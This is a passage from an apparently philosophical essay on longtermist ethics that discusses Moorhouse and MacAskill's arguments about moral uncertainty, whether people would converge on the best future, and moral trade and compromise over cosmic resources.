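The ranking of the ambitious option above the safe one also depends on the assumption that, on the unbounded theory, the worst future is only as bad as the best one is good. If the worst future were more than about 6.5 times as bad, the safe option would be better even on the unbounded theory (with a ratio of 7, the ambitious option is worth 0.7 − 0.7 = 0). The safe option would then be better on all three theories, so no choice of scale could reverse the ranking. MacAskill's weight of 4 to 10 for bads isn't an estimate of this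 ratio, but it suggests that a ratio of 6.5 is worth worrying about.

### Doing without a common scale

Some approaches don't need a common scale. Under My Favourite Theory, you follow whichever theory you find most likely. Three theories tie in this example, so the approach gives no answer. If you moved one percentage point of credence to the unbounded theory, you would choose the ambitious option, even though you would still have about two-thirds credence in theories on which the safe option is better.

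*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes a related problem. Suppose you have 10 per cent credence in egoism and 90 per cent in utilitarianism, with the 90 per cent split equally between ten slightly different versions. Egoism is then your favourite theory, because each version of utilitarianism gets only 9 per cent. My Favourite Option avoids this by choosing whatever is most likely to be permissible. In the choice between the safe and ambitious options, it selects the safe one, by two theories to one, but it ignores how much is at stake on each theory.

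Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. He offered this as a metaphor, and Newberry and Ord turned it into a procedure. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates bargain as though each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes. This gives even a large majority a reason to compromise with small groups.

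If the parliament could choose only between the two options, the safe one would win by two to one. But delegates can propose alternatives. They expect a vote that gives the safe option a two-thirds chance and the ambitious option one third. That lottery is worth about 0.23 on the unbounded theory, 0.71 on the ceiling-and-floor theory and −333 on the ceiling-only theory. Suppose somebody proposes a plan with a 30 per cent chance of a near-best future, 55 per cent of common-sense utopia, 15 per cent of extinction and none of dystopia. On the same three theories, the plan is worth 0.30, 0.74 and 0.74, so every delegation should prefer it to the lottery. If such a plan exists, a parliament is a good way to find it. *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2024) develops the idea using bargaining theory, the formal study of how parties reach agreements.

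Voting on one decision at a time can go wrong, however. Suppose each of three decisions offers a gain of 1 on two theories and a loss of 3 on the remaining one, with a different theory losing each time. A majority approves all three, and the total is −1 on every theory. If the delegates considered the decisions together, they would reject all three. But Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament which considered every decision in a lifetime at once would be too complex to give much guidance. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that My Favourite Theory, My Favourite Option and variance normalisation can fail in the same way. So methods that give up real comparisons between theories can lead to choices that are worse on every theory, even if they use statistics instead.

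### Refusing small chances of vast value

A person might instead want a rule that stops tiny chances of enormous value from dominating her decisions. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why this is difficult. In their example, God gives a dying man a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, then one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks worth taking because it offers ten times as many years at a slightly lower probability. After 50,000 swaps, the man has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

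If each swap is an improvement and "better than" is transitive, the final ticket must be better than the first. Beckstead and Thomas call this conclusion reckless. The timid alternative is that, at some point, even an enormous increase in the prize can't justify a tiny extra risk. A ceiling on value has this effect, but the best choice here can then depend on distant galaxies that we can't affect, as with the alien civilisations.

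Ignoring tiny probabilities wouldn't change the choice between the two options, because the smallest non-zero chance in either is 5 per cent. Someone who followed only the ceiling-and-floor theory, which limits both extremes, would choose the safe option by 0.77 to 0.6.

Being timid is harder when you are unsure which moral theory is right. Suppose that you and all the theories you take seriously rank prospects by expected utility, and that you prefer any option that is at least as good on every theory and better on at least one. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your own values are a weighted sum of the theories' values, with every weight above zero. If any of those theories is unbounded, so is the sum. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that any credence in a reckless theory makes you reckless too. Changing the scale can't prevent this, because it only changes the sizes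 of the weights.

They note that you could see this as an objection to using expected utility for moral uncertainty at all. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post responding to their paper, goes further and argues that formal decision theory breaks down when values are huge, so we can sometimes violate it without being irrational. Someone could then refuse the ambitious option because a one-in-ten chance of dystopia is too high, without doing the calculations above. But the post gives no rule for when to disregard the calculations, so someone else could disregard them and choose the ambitious option because it has a 70 per cent chance of a near-best future.

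## Would people come to agree on what is best, and act on it?

Even if very few futures are close to the best, people could still reach one if they knew what it looked like and wanted it enough. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill guessed that a future in which humanity survives would achieve less than 1 per cent of its potential value. Arguments about agreement and compromise raised his estimate to close to 10 per cent, and after further analysis he now estimates 5 to 10 per cent.

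Moorhouse and MacAskill use "WAM-convergence" for agreement that is widespread, accurate and motivational. Most people with power come to hold the same moral view, the view is correct (or, for an antirealist, the one she would endorse on reflection), and they care enough to act on it. The question is how likely this is in reasonably good conditions, where nothing has already put the best futures out of reach. Extinction could do that, as could an early lock-in, competition so fierce that nobody chooses where society goes, or false beliefs that spread easily and are nearly impossible to give up.

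Someone very confident in convergence shouldn't mind a world dictator much, because they would expect the dictator, given time and good advice, to work out what was valuable, come to want it and mostly achieve it. Moorhouse and MacAskill report that a surprising number of readers of their drafts believed this.

They also distinguish between wanting whatever is good and wanting particular things that happen to be good. Suppose Alice gives to a cancer charity because she thinks it's the best use of her money. If she would switch charities after learning that another did more good, she wants to do good *de dicto*, whatever that turns out to involve. If she would keep giving to the same charity because cancer killed her mother, she wants something good *de re*. There is nothing wrong with the second motive, and many philosophers find the first oddly fetishistic. But if near-best futures are a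 narrow target, people with the second kind of motive would reach one only by coincidence.

### The case for optimism

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes two ways the future could turn out well. People who want good lives for themselves might bargain their way to a world that suits them, or some people might have altruistic values and use their influence to build a valuable world. He expects the altruists to matter more, even if they control only 1 per cent of resources.

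Christiano thinks competition won't necessarily eliminate kindness, though people often assume it eventually will. He argues that anyone who cares about the far future has a reason to survive, gather resources and stop rivals from taking everything, whatever they plan to do later. Evolution favoured selfish drives because animals rarely plan far ahead and parents can't reliably pass on their values. Machines that plan well and copy their values exactly would have neither problem.

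Christiano argues that competition rewards patience. Suppose patient people own 1 per cent of the world's wealth and reinvest enough for it to grow by 4 per cent a year, while everyone else's grows by 2 per cent. After 500 years the patient people own more than 99 per cent. Since people's wishes for themselves mostly concern the near term, he expects the wishes that prevail to be about what society is like.

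Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that patient people can be selfish or badly misguided, and that selection may not have time to work. In the example above, the patient group owns only about 2.6 per cent of the wealth after 50 years. If the decisions that shape the far future are made within decades of AGI, patient people will have gained little from their patience by then.

Christiano also guesses that humanity's long-term wishes resemble people's stated moral views and would hold up fairly well under reflection. If bargaining succeeds, he expects a mixture of these wishes to be worse than his own values by perhaps a factor of 10, and probably not 1,000. He admits that his evidence comes mostly from academics and intellectuals.

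Losing a factor of 10 is optimistic only compared with losing everything. If a future built on his own values is worth 1, the mixture is worth about 0.1. That is far from mostly great, and it is roughly MacAskill's estimate of *F*, so the two disagree less than their tones suggest.

*An Argument for Why the Future May Be Good* argues more modestly that people are lazy rather than evil, so they cause suffering mainly when it saves them effort. The most efficient technologies don't seem to involve suffering, and preventing it should get cheaper, so even people who care only slightly will end up preventing most of it. This is a fairly good reason to expect factory farming to disappear. But a future without much suffering could still be tiny, or full of pleasant but mediocre lives, so the argument gives no reason to expect a future in the upper half of the scale.

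### What humanity would want if it knew more

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) suggests what a superintelligent AI should be built to do, given that its programmers can't be trusted to know what is best. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks it holds one, but the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A would follow his decision but not his "volition", Yudkowsky's term for what Fred would choose if he knew the facts.

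The AI would work out the same thing for all of humanity. It would estimate what we would want if we knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people we wish we were, and had done more of our growing up together. It would then act where those extrapolated wishes agree. Yudkowsky names three things that can go wrong with the estimate:

- Spread: the answer is unpredictable, because a person could develop in several directions.
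- Muddle: the person's wishes contradict each other, as when someone would complain both about getting a banana and about not getting one.
- Distance: the answer is so far from what the person thinks now that it would be hard to explain to them. At the extreme, they would find it incomprehensible.

His hope rests partly on moral growth. He points out how recently black Americans had to ride at the back of the bus, and thinks later generations may be as horrified by something we consider normal as we are by that. An AI that could foresee their reaction could help us recognize the problem sooner.

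Still, the proposal doesn't depend on people converging. Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI should leave options open and wait for people to decide. If human wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt should fail visibly and safely. Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that there is a single grand theory of morality for everyone to discover.

Yudkowsky also wants the AI to need much less agreement to rule out a narrow set of futures than to steer into one. On a fussy view, near-best futures are a very narrow set. Under this rule, the AI could prevent many disasters with fairly limited agreement, but it could aim for the best only if people's wishes already agreed closely. Yudkowsky had doubts about the rule before he finished the essay, because requiring broad agreement might make it too hard to improve on the programmers' first attempt.

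*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to hunt successfully and lead his tribe with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle. Giving the hunter more knowledge would probably replace his wishes rather than clarify them, and his new wishes could depend on what he was taught. Yudkowsky raises the same problem himself when he imagines Fred as a hunter-gatherer and asks whether today's Fred would recognise any of the people he might become.

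### Do people already agree?

Most people value health, wealth and freedom, and many disagreements that look moral are really about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. This suggests, but does not prove, that humanity already shares one set of values and just needs better information.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think this agreement is mostly about things that help with almost any goal. Today, the rival theories of wellbeing all support improving people's health and wealth. But once everyone is healthy and rich, people have to decide how to use their health and wealth, and the theories imply different answers.

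Pressure to conform also makes people look more alike than they are. The Mormon church endorsed polygamy until the US government pushed it to stop, and in 1890 its president received a revelation against the practice. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Such cases show that power can produce sincere agreement, but they don't show that what people agree on is true.

The other problem is that people have done very little moral reflection so far. Two walkers who set out from the same spot in different directions are still close after ten metres, but they may be very far apart after a hundred miles. Moorhouse and MacAskill model reflection as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people's views grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. People who can redesign their own minds, or choose advisers with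 different personalities, could diverge much faster.

However, the random walk mostly restates the disagreement, because it has no force pulling the walkers towards any particular place, and an optimist believes there is one. With even a weak pull towards the same spot, the distance between the walkers would level off instead of growing forever. We can't tell whether such a pull exists from how close together people are now.

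### Has moral progress been heading somewhere?

The best evidence for a pull towards agreement comes from history. Over the past few centuries, many societies have abandoned slavery, extended civil rights and given women more equal treatment. The World Values Survey, a long-running set of national polls, finds that societies move from traditional to secular values as they industrialise, and that their people care less about survival and more about expressing themselves as they turn to knowledge-based work. Even dictatorships now usually pretend to be democracies, which would have seemed bizarre 200 years ago.

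More recent data is less encouraging. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite a 2024 paper by Jackson and Medvedev, *Worldwide divergence of values*, which found that the gap in values between Western countries and the rest of the world had grown over 40 years. Acceptance of divorce, homosexuality and euthanasia, for example, rose in Europe, Oceania and the Americas but stayed level or fell in Africa and Asia. Moorhouse and MacAskill hadn't vetted the paper, and they note that the results of such studies depend on which values researchers measure.

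A widening gap could mean that all regions are moving in the same direction and the leaders are moving faster, but falling support in some regions suggests otherwise. Either way, attitudes to divorce are weak evidence about how people would value digital minds or distant galaxies.

Even if values were converging, we would need a reason to think they were converging on the right ones. Modern people got their values from modern society, so it isn't surprising that they approve of the direction it took. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that liberal values may have spread because the countries that happened to hold them industrialised first and won the major wars. Those values may also suit economies that depend on educated workers, in which case they could fade once human labour has no economic value.

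Progress also looks patchier from some moral views than others. On the total view, smaller families may have been an enormous loss, since the United States would have over a billion people if fertility had never dropped below four children per woman. Anyone who cares about animals can point to factory farming, which didn't exist in 1900.

The reply that matters most for the far future is that some victims can't argue for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill think many past moral gains came because the victims organised, protested and made their own case. Chickens can't do that, and people kill about 200 million of them every day. People who never come to exist can't do it either. Designers could also build digital minds that never complain and truly enjoy a kind of servitude that is nevertheless bad.

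This goes a little too far, because outsiders have sometimes done much to end an injustice. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention that many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. But enslaved people could describe what was happening to them, and their testimony helped persuade outsiders. A mind designed to be content would not give outsiders such testimony, because it would say that everything was fine.

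### Would better advice settle it?

Perhaps people disagree about ethics because ethics is too hard for them. Bostrom compares our best philosophers to dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do it at all. A superintelligent adviser could correct people's factual mistakes, point out errors in their reasoning, and simulate how their views would develop over millions of years from many different starting points.

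Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that AI will probably become better at ethical reasoning than any human. They doubt that this would lead people to agree, partly because correcting people's mistakes doesn't remove the differences in what they cared about to begin with. People may also limit what an AI adviser is allowed to question. Politicians mostly pick advisers who share their outlook and ask them how to achieve their goals, not whether the goals are wrong. An environmentalist or a religious believer might do the same with an AI.

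Others may not want moral advice at all. If you were buying your partner a birthday present and suspected that, after a thousand years of reflection, you would see no reason to favour your partner over a stranger, you would probably buy the present anyway. Carlsmith discusses how alien a much more reflective version of yourself might seem, and why you might not defer to it, in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021).

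The adviser could try to explain each step, but Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to explaining online privacy to a Sumerian priest. They suspect that most people today would find the idea of reflecting on the good confusing, expect it to change nothing, or dislike the person they would become. They offer no survey to support this guess, and it concerns people who have never had a patient, trustworthy adviser. Children regularly grow up to endorse things they couldn't have understood at six. The comparison with the priest is therefore a better argument against quick persuasion than against persuasion over a long life.

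### Would abundance make people altruistic?

After AGI, the people making the big decisions might be millions of times richer than anyone is now. A person can enjoy only so many meals and houses, so even someone who cares only slightly about doing good might spend nearly all their wealth on it.

We can express this with a quasilinear utility function, which adds a term that flattens out to a term that doesn't:

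*U*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *y*

Here *x* is spending on yourself, *y* is spending on others, and *f*(*x*) rises more and more slowly as *x* grows. Take *f*(*x*) = *a* ln *x*. An extra dollar on yourself adds *a*/*x*, while an extra dollar on others always adds 1. You spend on yourself until *x* reaches *a* and give away everything after that. If *a* is $1 million a year, someone with an income of $1 million gives nothing, someone with $10 million gives 90 per cent, and someone with $1 billion gives 99.9 per cent. If you care about others only a tenth as much, the threshold rises to $10 million, which would still be a tiny share of the income of someone who owned a galaxy.

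Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that most resources will go to whichever wishes are hardest to satisfy, but those wishes needn't be altruistic. Someone might want 2,000 years of bliss twice as much as 1,000, or want ever more shrines to himself, or want more galaxies just to own them. Rivals might each want the larger galactic art installation. A third term, 1.1*z*, can represent such wishes, where *z* is spending on collecting galaxies. A dollar spent on galaxies is then always worth more to this person than a dollar given away, so he gives nothing at any income. A slight preference for galaxies now determines where most resources go, as a slight preference for doing good did before.

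Giving by today's very rich offers a rough test. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that return. They reached this rough figure by taking the $190 billion that everyone worth over $30 million gave in 2022 and attributing about a quarter of it to billionaires, who hold about a quarter of that group's wealth. Across the population, richer people don't seem to give a noticeably larger share, and within rich countries they may give a smaller one.

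The 6 per cent figure is less damning than it looks. Billionaires reinvest most of their returns, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say that philanthropy could be 20 to 50 per cent of what they spend. Some of the reinvested money may go to good causes later. Christiano thinks patient altruists will inherit the future, and they too would appear to give little in this data because they would be saving their money.

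On the other hand, a gift to one's old university counts as philanthropy, so the figure overstates how much money goes to whatever does the most good. And nobody has data on people a million times richer than today's billionaires. The figures are therefore only a weak reason to doubt that wealth alone makes people generous. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect a larger share of resources to go to altruism than today, but see no strong reason to expect that share to be a majority.

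### If there are moral facts

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not morality is objective. If moral realism is true, everyone could find the same right answer, but they think it would probably strike most people as weird or even alien. People might then agree on what is right but not do it.

The problem takes two forms, depending on how moral beliefs relate to motives. Internalists think that sincerely believing an act is wrong always gives you some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, people who suspect that the moral truth would require sacrifices have a reason not to learn it, much as people avoid being lectured about charity. Externalists think you can believe an act is wrong and have no motivation to avoid it. If they are right, people may learn the truth and ignore it, like those who agree that they ought to give more to charity and never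 do.

The claim that moral truth is probably alien, meaning very far from anything we find attractive, needs more support than it gets. Realists usually treat our considered intuitions as evidence about what is right, but if the claim is true, those intuitions are poor evidence. That would also weaken the case for fussy views, which relies on intuitions about cases like scale tipping.

The abundance argument also works better under realism. Its main weakness was that people's hardest-to-satisfy wishes might be for many different things. If everyone believed the same moral truth and cared about it even slightly, their surplus wealth could at least go toward one large shared goal, provided they had no selfish wishes that were equally hard to satisfy. So realism makes a great future considerably more likely than Moorhouse and MacAskill's summary suggests, though it doesn't guarantee one.

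### If there are no moral facts

If there are no objective moral facts, what is good is closer to what people want, but people have less reason to converge. On the simplest form of subjectivism, an outcome is better if you prefer it, so accurate convergence would mean everybody else coming to share your current preferences. That clearly won't happen, if only because other people won't come to care more about feeding you than about feeding people in general.

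A more careful subjectivist identifies the good with what she would want after ideal reflection. Agreement then depends on whether different people would reach the same conclusions after reflecting this way. They might if there were one objectively correct way to reflect, but a person who doubts that there are objective facts about value will probably doubt that too. If she chooses the method herself, she has to decide how much to trust intuitions over simple theories, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far she is willing to move from her starting views, and people will disagree about these choices as well. Moorhouse and MacAskill draw on Carlsmith's essay for this point.

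Moorhouse and MacAskill's main example is a pair of people who both become classical utilitarians. To agree on the best future, the two still need to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences contain the most of it, and what kind and size of brain produces those experiences most efficiently. There may be a vast range of possible experiences that no human has ever had, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are extremely unlikely to lead both people to the same one. Most people will also disagree about questions the two utilitarians have already settled, such as whether anything besides pleasure matters.

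Small chances of disagreement add up over many questions. If two people have an 80 per cent chance of agreeing on each of ten independent questions, they have only about an 11 per cent chance of agreeing on all ten.

But disagreement matters only if each side thinks the other's option is much worse than its own. Suppose my neighbour and I favour different kinds of bliss, and I think hers is 80 per cent as good as mine. If the universe is filled with her kind, the future is still mostly great by my standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that, as they argued earlier, value is fat-tailed, so nearly all experiences are worth less than half as much as the best one. The evidence for that claim was weak. Even if it is true of experiences in general, two careful hedonists would be choosing from the top of the range, and each might find the other's favourite excellent.

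An antirealist can also argue that some experiences attract whoever is having them and others repel, which gives everyone a natural target. Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that people value plenty of unpleasant experiences, such as hard exercise and sad films. Some readers also responded that, after reflecting, people would want others to get what those others want, especially others who resemble their own current selves. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this expectation to a six-year-old's certainty that he and his classmate will be best friends forever.

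This second half of the dilemma makes a convincing case that people won't agree exactly, and antirealists who also hold a linear, fat-tailed view should expect to be disappointed. More relaxed views require much less agreement, and the argument doesn't show that people can't reach it.

### How much to bet on agreement

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that gaining as much power as you can isn't the only way to get a great future, even if nobody else will ever share your values. They support this with rough arithmetic. Suppose you hold a billionth of the world's power, nobody's values converge, and the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if you controlled everything. Multiplying your power by 100 over a lifetime would raise the future's value to only a millionth of what it would be under your full control.

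If humans, aliens and AIs would mostly converge, and survival is at 80 per cent and flourishing at 10 per cent, then raising the chance of survival by one part in 100,000 also adds a millionth. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a life devoted to the problem could achieve more than that, so people should act mostly as though broad agreement is possible. They consider an in-between world, where humans agree with each other but not with aliens or AIs, less likely than either extreme. Shared human preferences seem too vague to pick out a narrow target, while a strong argument or something in the nature of good experiences could attract any kind of mind.

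The comparison treats total control in the first world as equal in value to the best feasible future in the second. This is a choice of common scale, like those needed for moral uncertainty. MacAskill says his own preferences would give the first world lower stakes anyway. He and Moorhouse admit that the argument fails for anyone already extremely powerful, and those are the people it would be most useful to persuade.

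Even partial agreement could help, because a minority that found the right view might get much of what it wanted by trading with others. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is the most likely route to a great future if only a narrow range of futures would count as great.

### Could self-interest get there alone?

The world is far richer than it was a few centuries ago, though hardly anyone has worked to make the whole world rich. People pursued wealth for themselves and their families and found that trade and cooperation helped them get it. Perhaps people who pursue good lives for themselves could produce a near-best future in the same way, as in the first of Christiano's two pictures.

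Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a set of views on which people might come to agree on what is best and act on it. Value would have to be the total of everyone's wellbeing, and good experiences would have to make whoever has them believe that they are good. People looking for a better life would then keep finding the same wonderful experiences and choosing them. But the best experiences might be so alien that no human could have them and remain the same person, just as a bat couldn't understand human life without ceasing to be a bat. In that case, a selfish person would have no reason to create them, because somebody else would be the one to have them.

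Self-interest also does little for people who don't exist yet. Christiano thinks large populations are a huge source of value, and selfish people have no reason to create as many happy people as they could. They might fill the world with machines that feel nothing, or with minds that crave survival but never enjoy life, if those were more useful. Nature and beauty may be valuable even when they benefit no one in particular, and selfish people would protect them only when they benefited from doing so.

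Some valuable things might come about as side effects. Almost any ambitious project requires knowledge and engineering, so people will produce a lot of both while pursuing other goals, which adds value if knowledge and engineering are good in themselves. But Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that someone who finds books useful will own far fewer than someone who loves owning books. Likewise, a civilisation that wants knowledge only for its uses will stop seeking more once it has enough for those uses.

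Self-interest comes much closer to producing the best future on views where only the people alive now count, because by pursuing their own good they would be directly pursuing what matters. But they could still fall short. If hedonism is true, the best life available might involve becoming something that does nothing except feel bliss, and many people would turn that down, perhaps reasonably.

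## Compromise futures: how rival moral views could each get most of what they want

People who never agree about what matters can still strike bargains. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes two friends, Victoria and Paul. Victoria is a vegetarian because of how much animals suffer on modern farms. Paul gives 10 per cent of his income to fight poverty, and eats meat mostly because it's convenient. They agree that Victoria will give 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty and Paul will give up meat. Paul doesn't think animals matter morally, but by giving up meat he gets several hundred dollars a year donated to the poor. Victoria cares less about poverty than about animals, but for a modest sum she roughly doubles the animal suffering she prevents.

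Ord calls this moral trade, meaning trade that is possible because the parties' moral views differ. In *Ethics trading*, for example, Kaufman (2015) describes sometimes passing up meat so that a vegan friend who misses cheese can eat some cheese.

Compromise can work even for people on opposite sides of an issue. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun control charity. Because the gifts would roughly cancel out, they agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead, which they both like. Even if each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, each would value the original pair of gifts at only a net $500 to their own cause. So each still gains from the deal if they think a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to that cause.

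### How a moral bargain works

Ord treats each possible arrangement as a pair of numbers, one for how good it is on each person's moral view. An arrangement is Pareto optimal if no other is better on one view and at least as good on the other. The default is what happens without a deal. Neither side would freely accept less, so they bargain over the arrangements that both think improve on it.

Sometimes no single arrangement suits both sides. Suppose two people will each achieve 10, by their own standards, if they spend the afternoon on separate projects. Working together on either project would be worth 18 to its owner and 8 to the other person, so each would refuse to join the other's project. But choosing the project by coin flip has an expected value of 13 for each of them, and any lottery that gives each project between a 20 and an 80 per cent chance is at least as good for both as working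 alone. They could also agree on one project and have its owner compensate the other, for example by redirecting some charitable donations.

The main practical obstacle is trust, which Ord divides into two parts. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't eating meat, and that he wouldn't have given it up anyway. Contracts and deposits help with the first problem but not the second. A person might even start eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay him to stop.

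Moorhouse and MacAskill expect superintelligence to make moral trade much easier, through unbreakable contracts and vast numbers of AI delegates that look for good deals. That would mostly solve the first problem. The second might remain unless the delegates could also work out what each person would have done without the deal.

### Dividing the galaxies

The gains could be far larger in space. Suppose half of all power belongs to people who think common-sense utopia achieves nearly all possible value, and the other half to total utilitarians. If they split the 20 billion reachable galaxies equally, the first group gets everything it needs and has almost ten billion galaxies to spare. The utilitarians get only half the value they think possible, because on their view value grows in proportion to resources.

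Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the people who want a common-sense utopia build it in the Milky Way, while the utilitarians take all the other galaxies. The first group still scores close to 1. The utilitarians lose one galaxy in 20 billion and score 0.99999999995. The first group would want something in return for its share of the other galaxies, but the utilitarians' half of the Milky Way might be enough.

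The same deal could help a small minority. If the utilitarians started with only a thousandth of the galaxies, trade could take them from 0.001 to nearly 1, just as a multi-millionaire could end up with most of the world's Julius Caesar coins because he wants them much more than their owners do.

All this assumes that the easygoing group has no use for the spare galaxies. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that this may depend on when the bargaining happens. Their example is Nash bargaining, a standard solution in bargaining theory that picks the arrangement with the largest product of the parties' gains compared with no deal. Suppose the easygoing group gets value *x*/(*x* + 0.01) from a share *x* of all resources, so 1 per cent of resources gives it about half its maximum value. The utilitarians get 1 − *x*, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The product is largest when *x* is about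 0.09. The easygoing group then gets 0.90 and the utilitarians 0.91, so the future is near-best on both views.

Now suppose they bargain after the easygoing group has become enormously rich. Its members already have the lives they wanted, with or without a deal. They still mildly want more galaxies, and that desire doesn't weaken as they get more. The two sides' gains are now proportional to *x* and 1 − *x*, so Nash bargaining gives each side half.

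So there is a case for bargaining early. People also don't yet know what they would want after long reflection, which might make them more willing to accept a fair procedure. But they would be dividing the universe before most of them had thought at all about what to do with it.

### When both sides want everything

Dividing the galaxies can't satisfy two groups with linear views. If each group uses its share of the resources in the way it thinks best, and gets no value from what the other does, a group with share *s* scores *s* and the other scores 1 − *s*, so no division gets both above 0.5.

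Two groups with rival moral views could each get most of what they want from a hybrid good, a use of resources that scores well on both views. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a hedonist and someone who cares mostly about wisdom could create beings who are both very blissful and very wise. If two such groups have equal shares of resources and use them separately, each view gets a score of 0.5. If the blissful and wise lives are 90 per cent as good as the best possible on each view, devoting everything to them raises both scores to 0.9.

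If the hybrid good achieves a fraction *h* of the best on both views, devoting all resources to it is better for both groups than splitting them only when *h* is greater than each group's share. With *h* at 0.8, a group that owns 90 per cent of the resources would refuse to devote everything to the hybrid good, but it could agree to devote part. If 40 per cent goes to the hybrid good and 60 per cent to the larger group's favourite use, the larger group scores 0.92 instead of 0.9, and the smaller one 0.32 instead of 0.1. For partial deals like this, *h* only needs to be above 0.5.

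Religious rivals may have no such option. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine Annie and Bob, who both think worship is what matters but worship different gods. If Annie sees no value in worship of Bob's god, and no single act can honour both, *h* is zero and they can only split the resources. Either of them might do better compromising with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment, because a forest can contain a temple. Moral views that look alike can therefore be harder to reconcile than ones with little in common.

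For most pairs of linear views, Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that *h* is high, because the best use of resources on each view is probably very specific. Whether a hybrid beats splitting the resources depends on how value is distributed, as the two distributions from the earlier discussion of fat tails show. Suppose two groups' ratings of possible uses are unrelated, and count the top 1 in 1,000 on each view as the best. A use in the top 3.2 per cent on both views is equally rare. If value follows a bell curve, that use is worth about 85 per cent of the best on both views, so the hybrid is much better than splitting. If the logarithm of value follows a bell curve, the same use is worth only about 29 per cent, and the groups should split the resources.

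But on the bell curve, 83 per cent of uses were already worth more than half as much as the best, so neither group would have minded the other's choices very much. Hybrid goods seem to be easiest to find when they are least needed. (Future engineers could of course design hybrids on purpose, which might do better than these ratings suggest.)

Even a perfect hybrid has limited benefits. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) notes that two groups with equal shares can at most double their scores. For each of a hundred groups to gain a hundredfold, one use of resources would have to be nearly ideal for all of them.

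Some ambitious views may be easier to accommodate. In an interview with Wiblin recorded for the 80,000 Hours podcast in February 2026, MacAskill described a "saturation view", on which diversity is valuable in itself and extra copies of the same kind of life add less and less value. Unlike Annie, someone who held this view might welcome a few galaxies full of other people's strange projects.

### What a rich civilisation would still trade

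Some of today's reasons for trade may disappear. Investors often trade because they disagree about the future, and they would disagree less if they all had superintelligent advisers. Moorhouse and MacAskill list four differences that could outlast this:

- Place. Some people may care much more about our own solar system than about distant galaxies, and others may not care at all.
- Kind of resource. One group may want rocky planets at a comfortable distance from a star, another may want to preserve beautiful regions of space, and a third may only want energy.
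- Time. Someone who discounts the future by 2 per cent a year values a star that becomes available in 1,000 years at about two billionths of the same star today. A patient buyer could get it almost for free.
- Risk. Nobody may be able to know in advance whether aliens have already settled a distant galaxy. A cautious group could sell its claim to a group that is happy to gamble.

Most of these trades would happen before anyone had travelled very far, so people would trade claims to resources, not the resources themselves.

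However, most of these differences disappear when both groups hold impartial, linear views. Neither cares where a galaxy is or when its value arrives, and both are neutral about risk. They may also want the same kind of resource. If they disagree only about which experience to fill the galaxies with, they have very little to trade. This is why Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly-great future through compromise is likely on some bounded views, provided nobody carries out threats, and unlikely on most linear ones.

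### How much would the right people own?

If the correct view is linear and hybrid goods are scarce, the value of the future depends mainly on how many resources the people who hold that view end up with. People with easily satisfied preferences would sell their spare galaxies, so those with linear preferences of any kind, including selfish ones, would compete for them. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that if 1 in *N* people are altruists of the right sort when the bargaining happens, they will make up something like 10 in *N* of the people with roughly linear preferences.

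Their reason is that hardly anyone today cares about what happens on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually altruistic. If all the altruists have linear preferences, the factor of 10 means that one person in ten has them. The table shows how the altruists' share changes with that proportion, assuming that everyone starts with equal wealth and that people with other preferences sell out completely.

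| People with linear preferences | Altruists' share if they are 1 in 100 | Altruists' share if they are 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 5% |
| 10% (the guess) | 10% | 1% |
| 50% | 2% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 1% | 0.1% |

Even on Moorhouse and MacAskill's guess, the altruists would need to be 5 per cent of the population to own half of everything. At one in a million, the smallest minority the two consider, the altruists would own a hundred-thousandth of everything.

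The guess also looks optimistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves say that reflection and great wealth could make linear preferences much more common. If nearly everyone ends up spending mostly on something they value linearly, even if it is only more copies of themselves, the factor of 10 shrinks to about 1.

### Would expansion leave anything to share?

A compromise also needs resources that nobody has wasted. Suppose two civilisations start to settle an empty universe at the same time. One wants to fill it with happy lives, and the other only wants to spread as fast as possible. If making lives happy slows the first one down, the second might take nearly everything.

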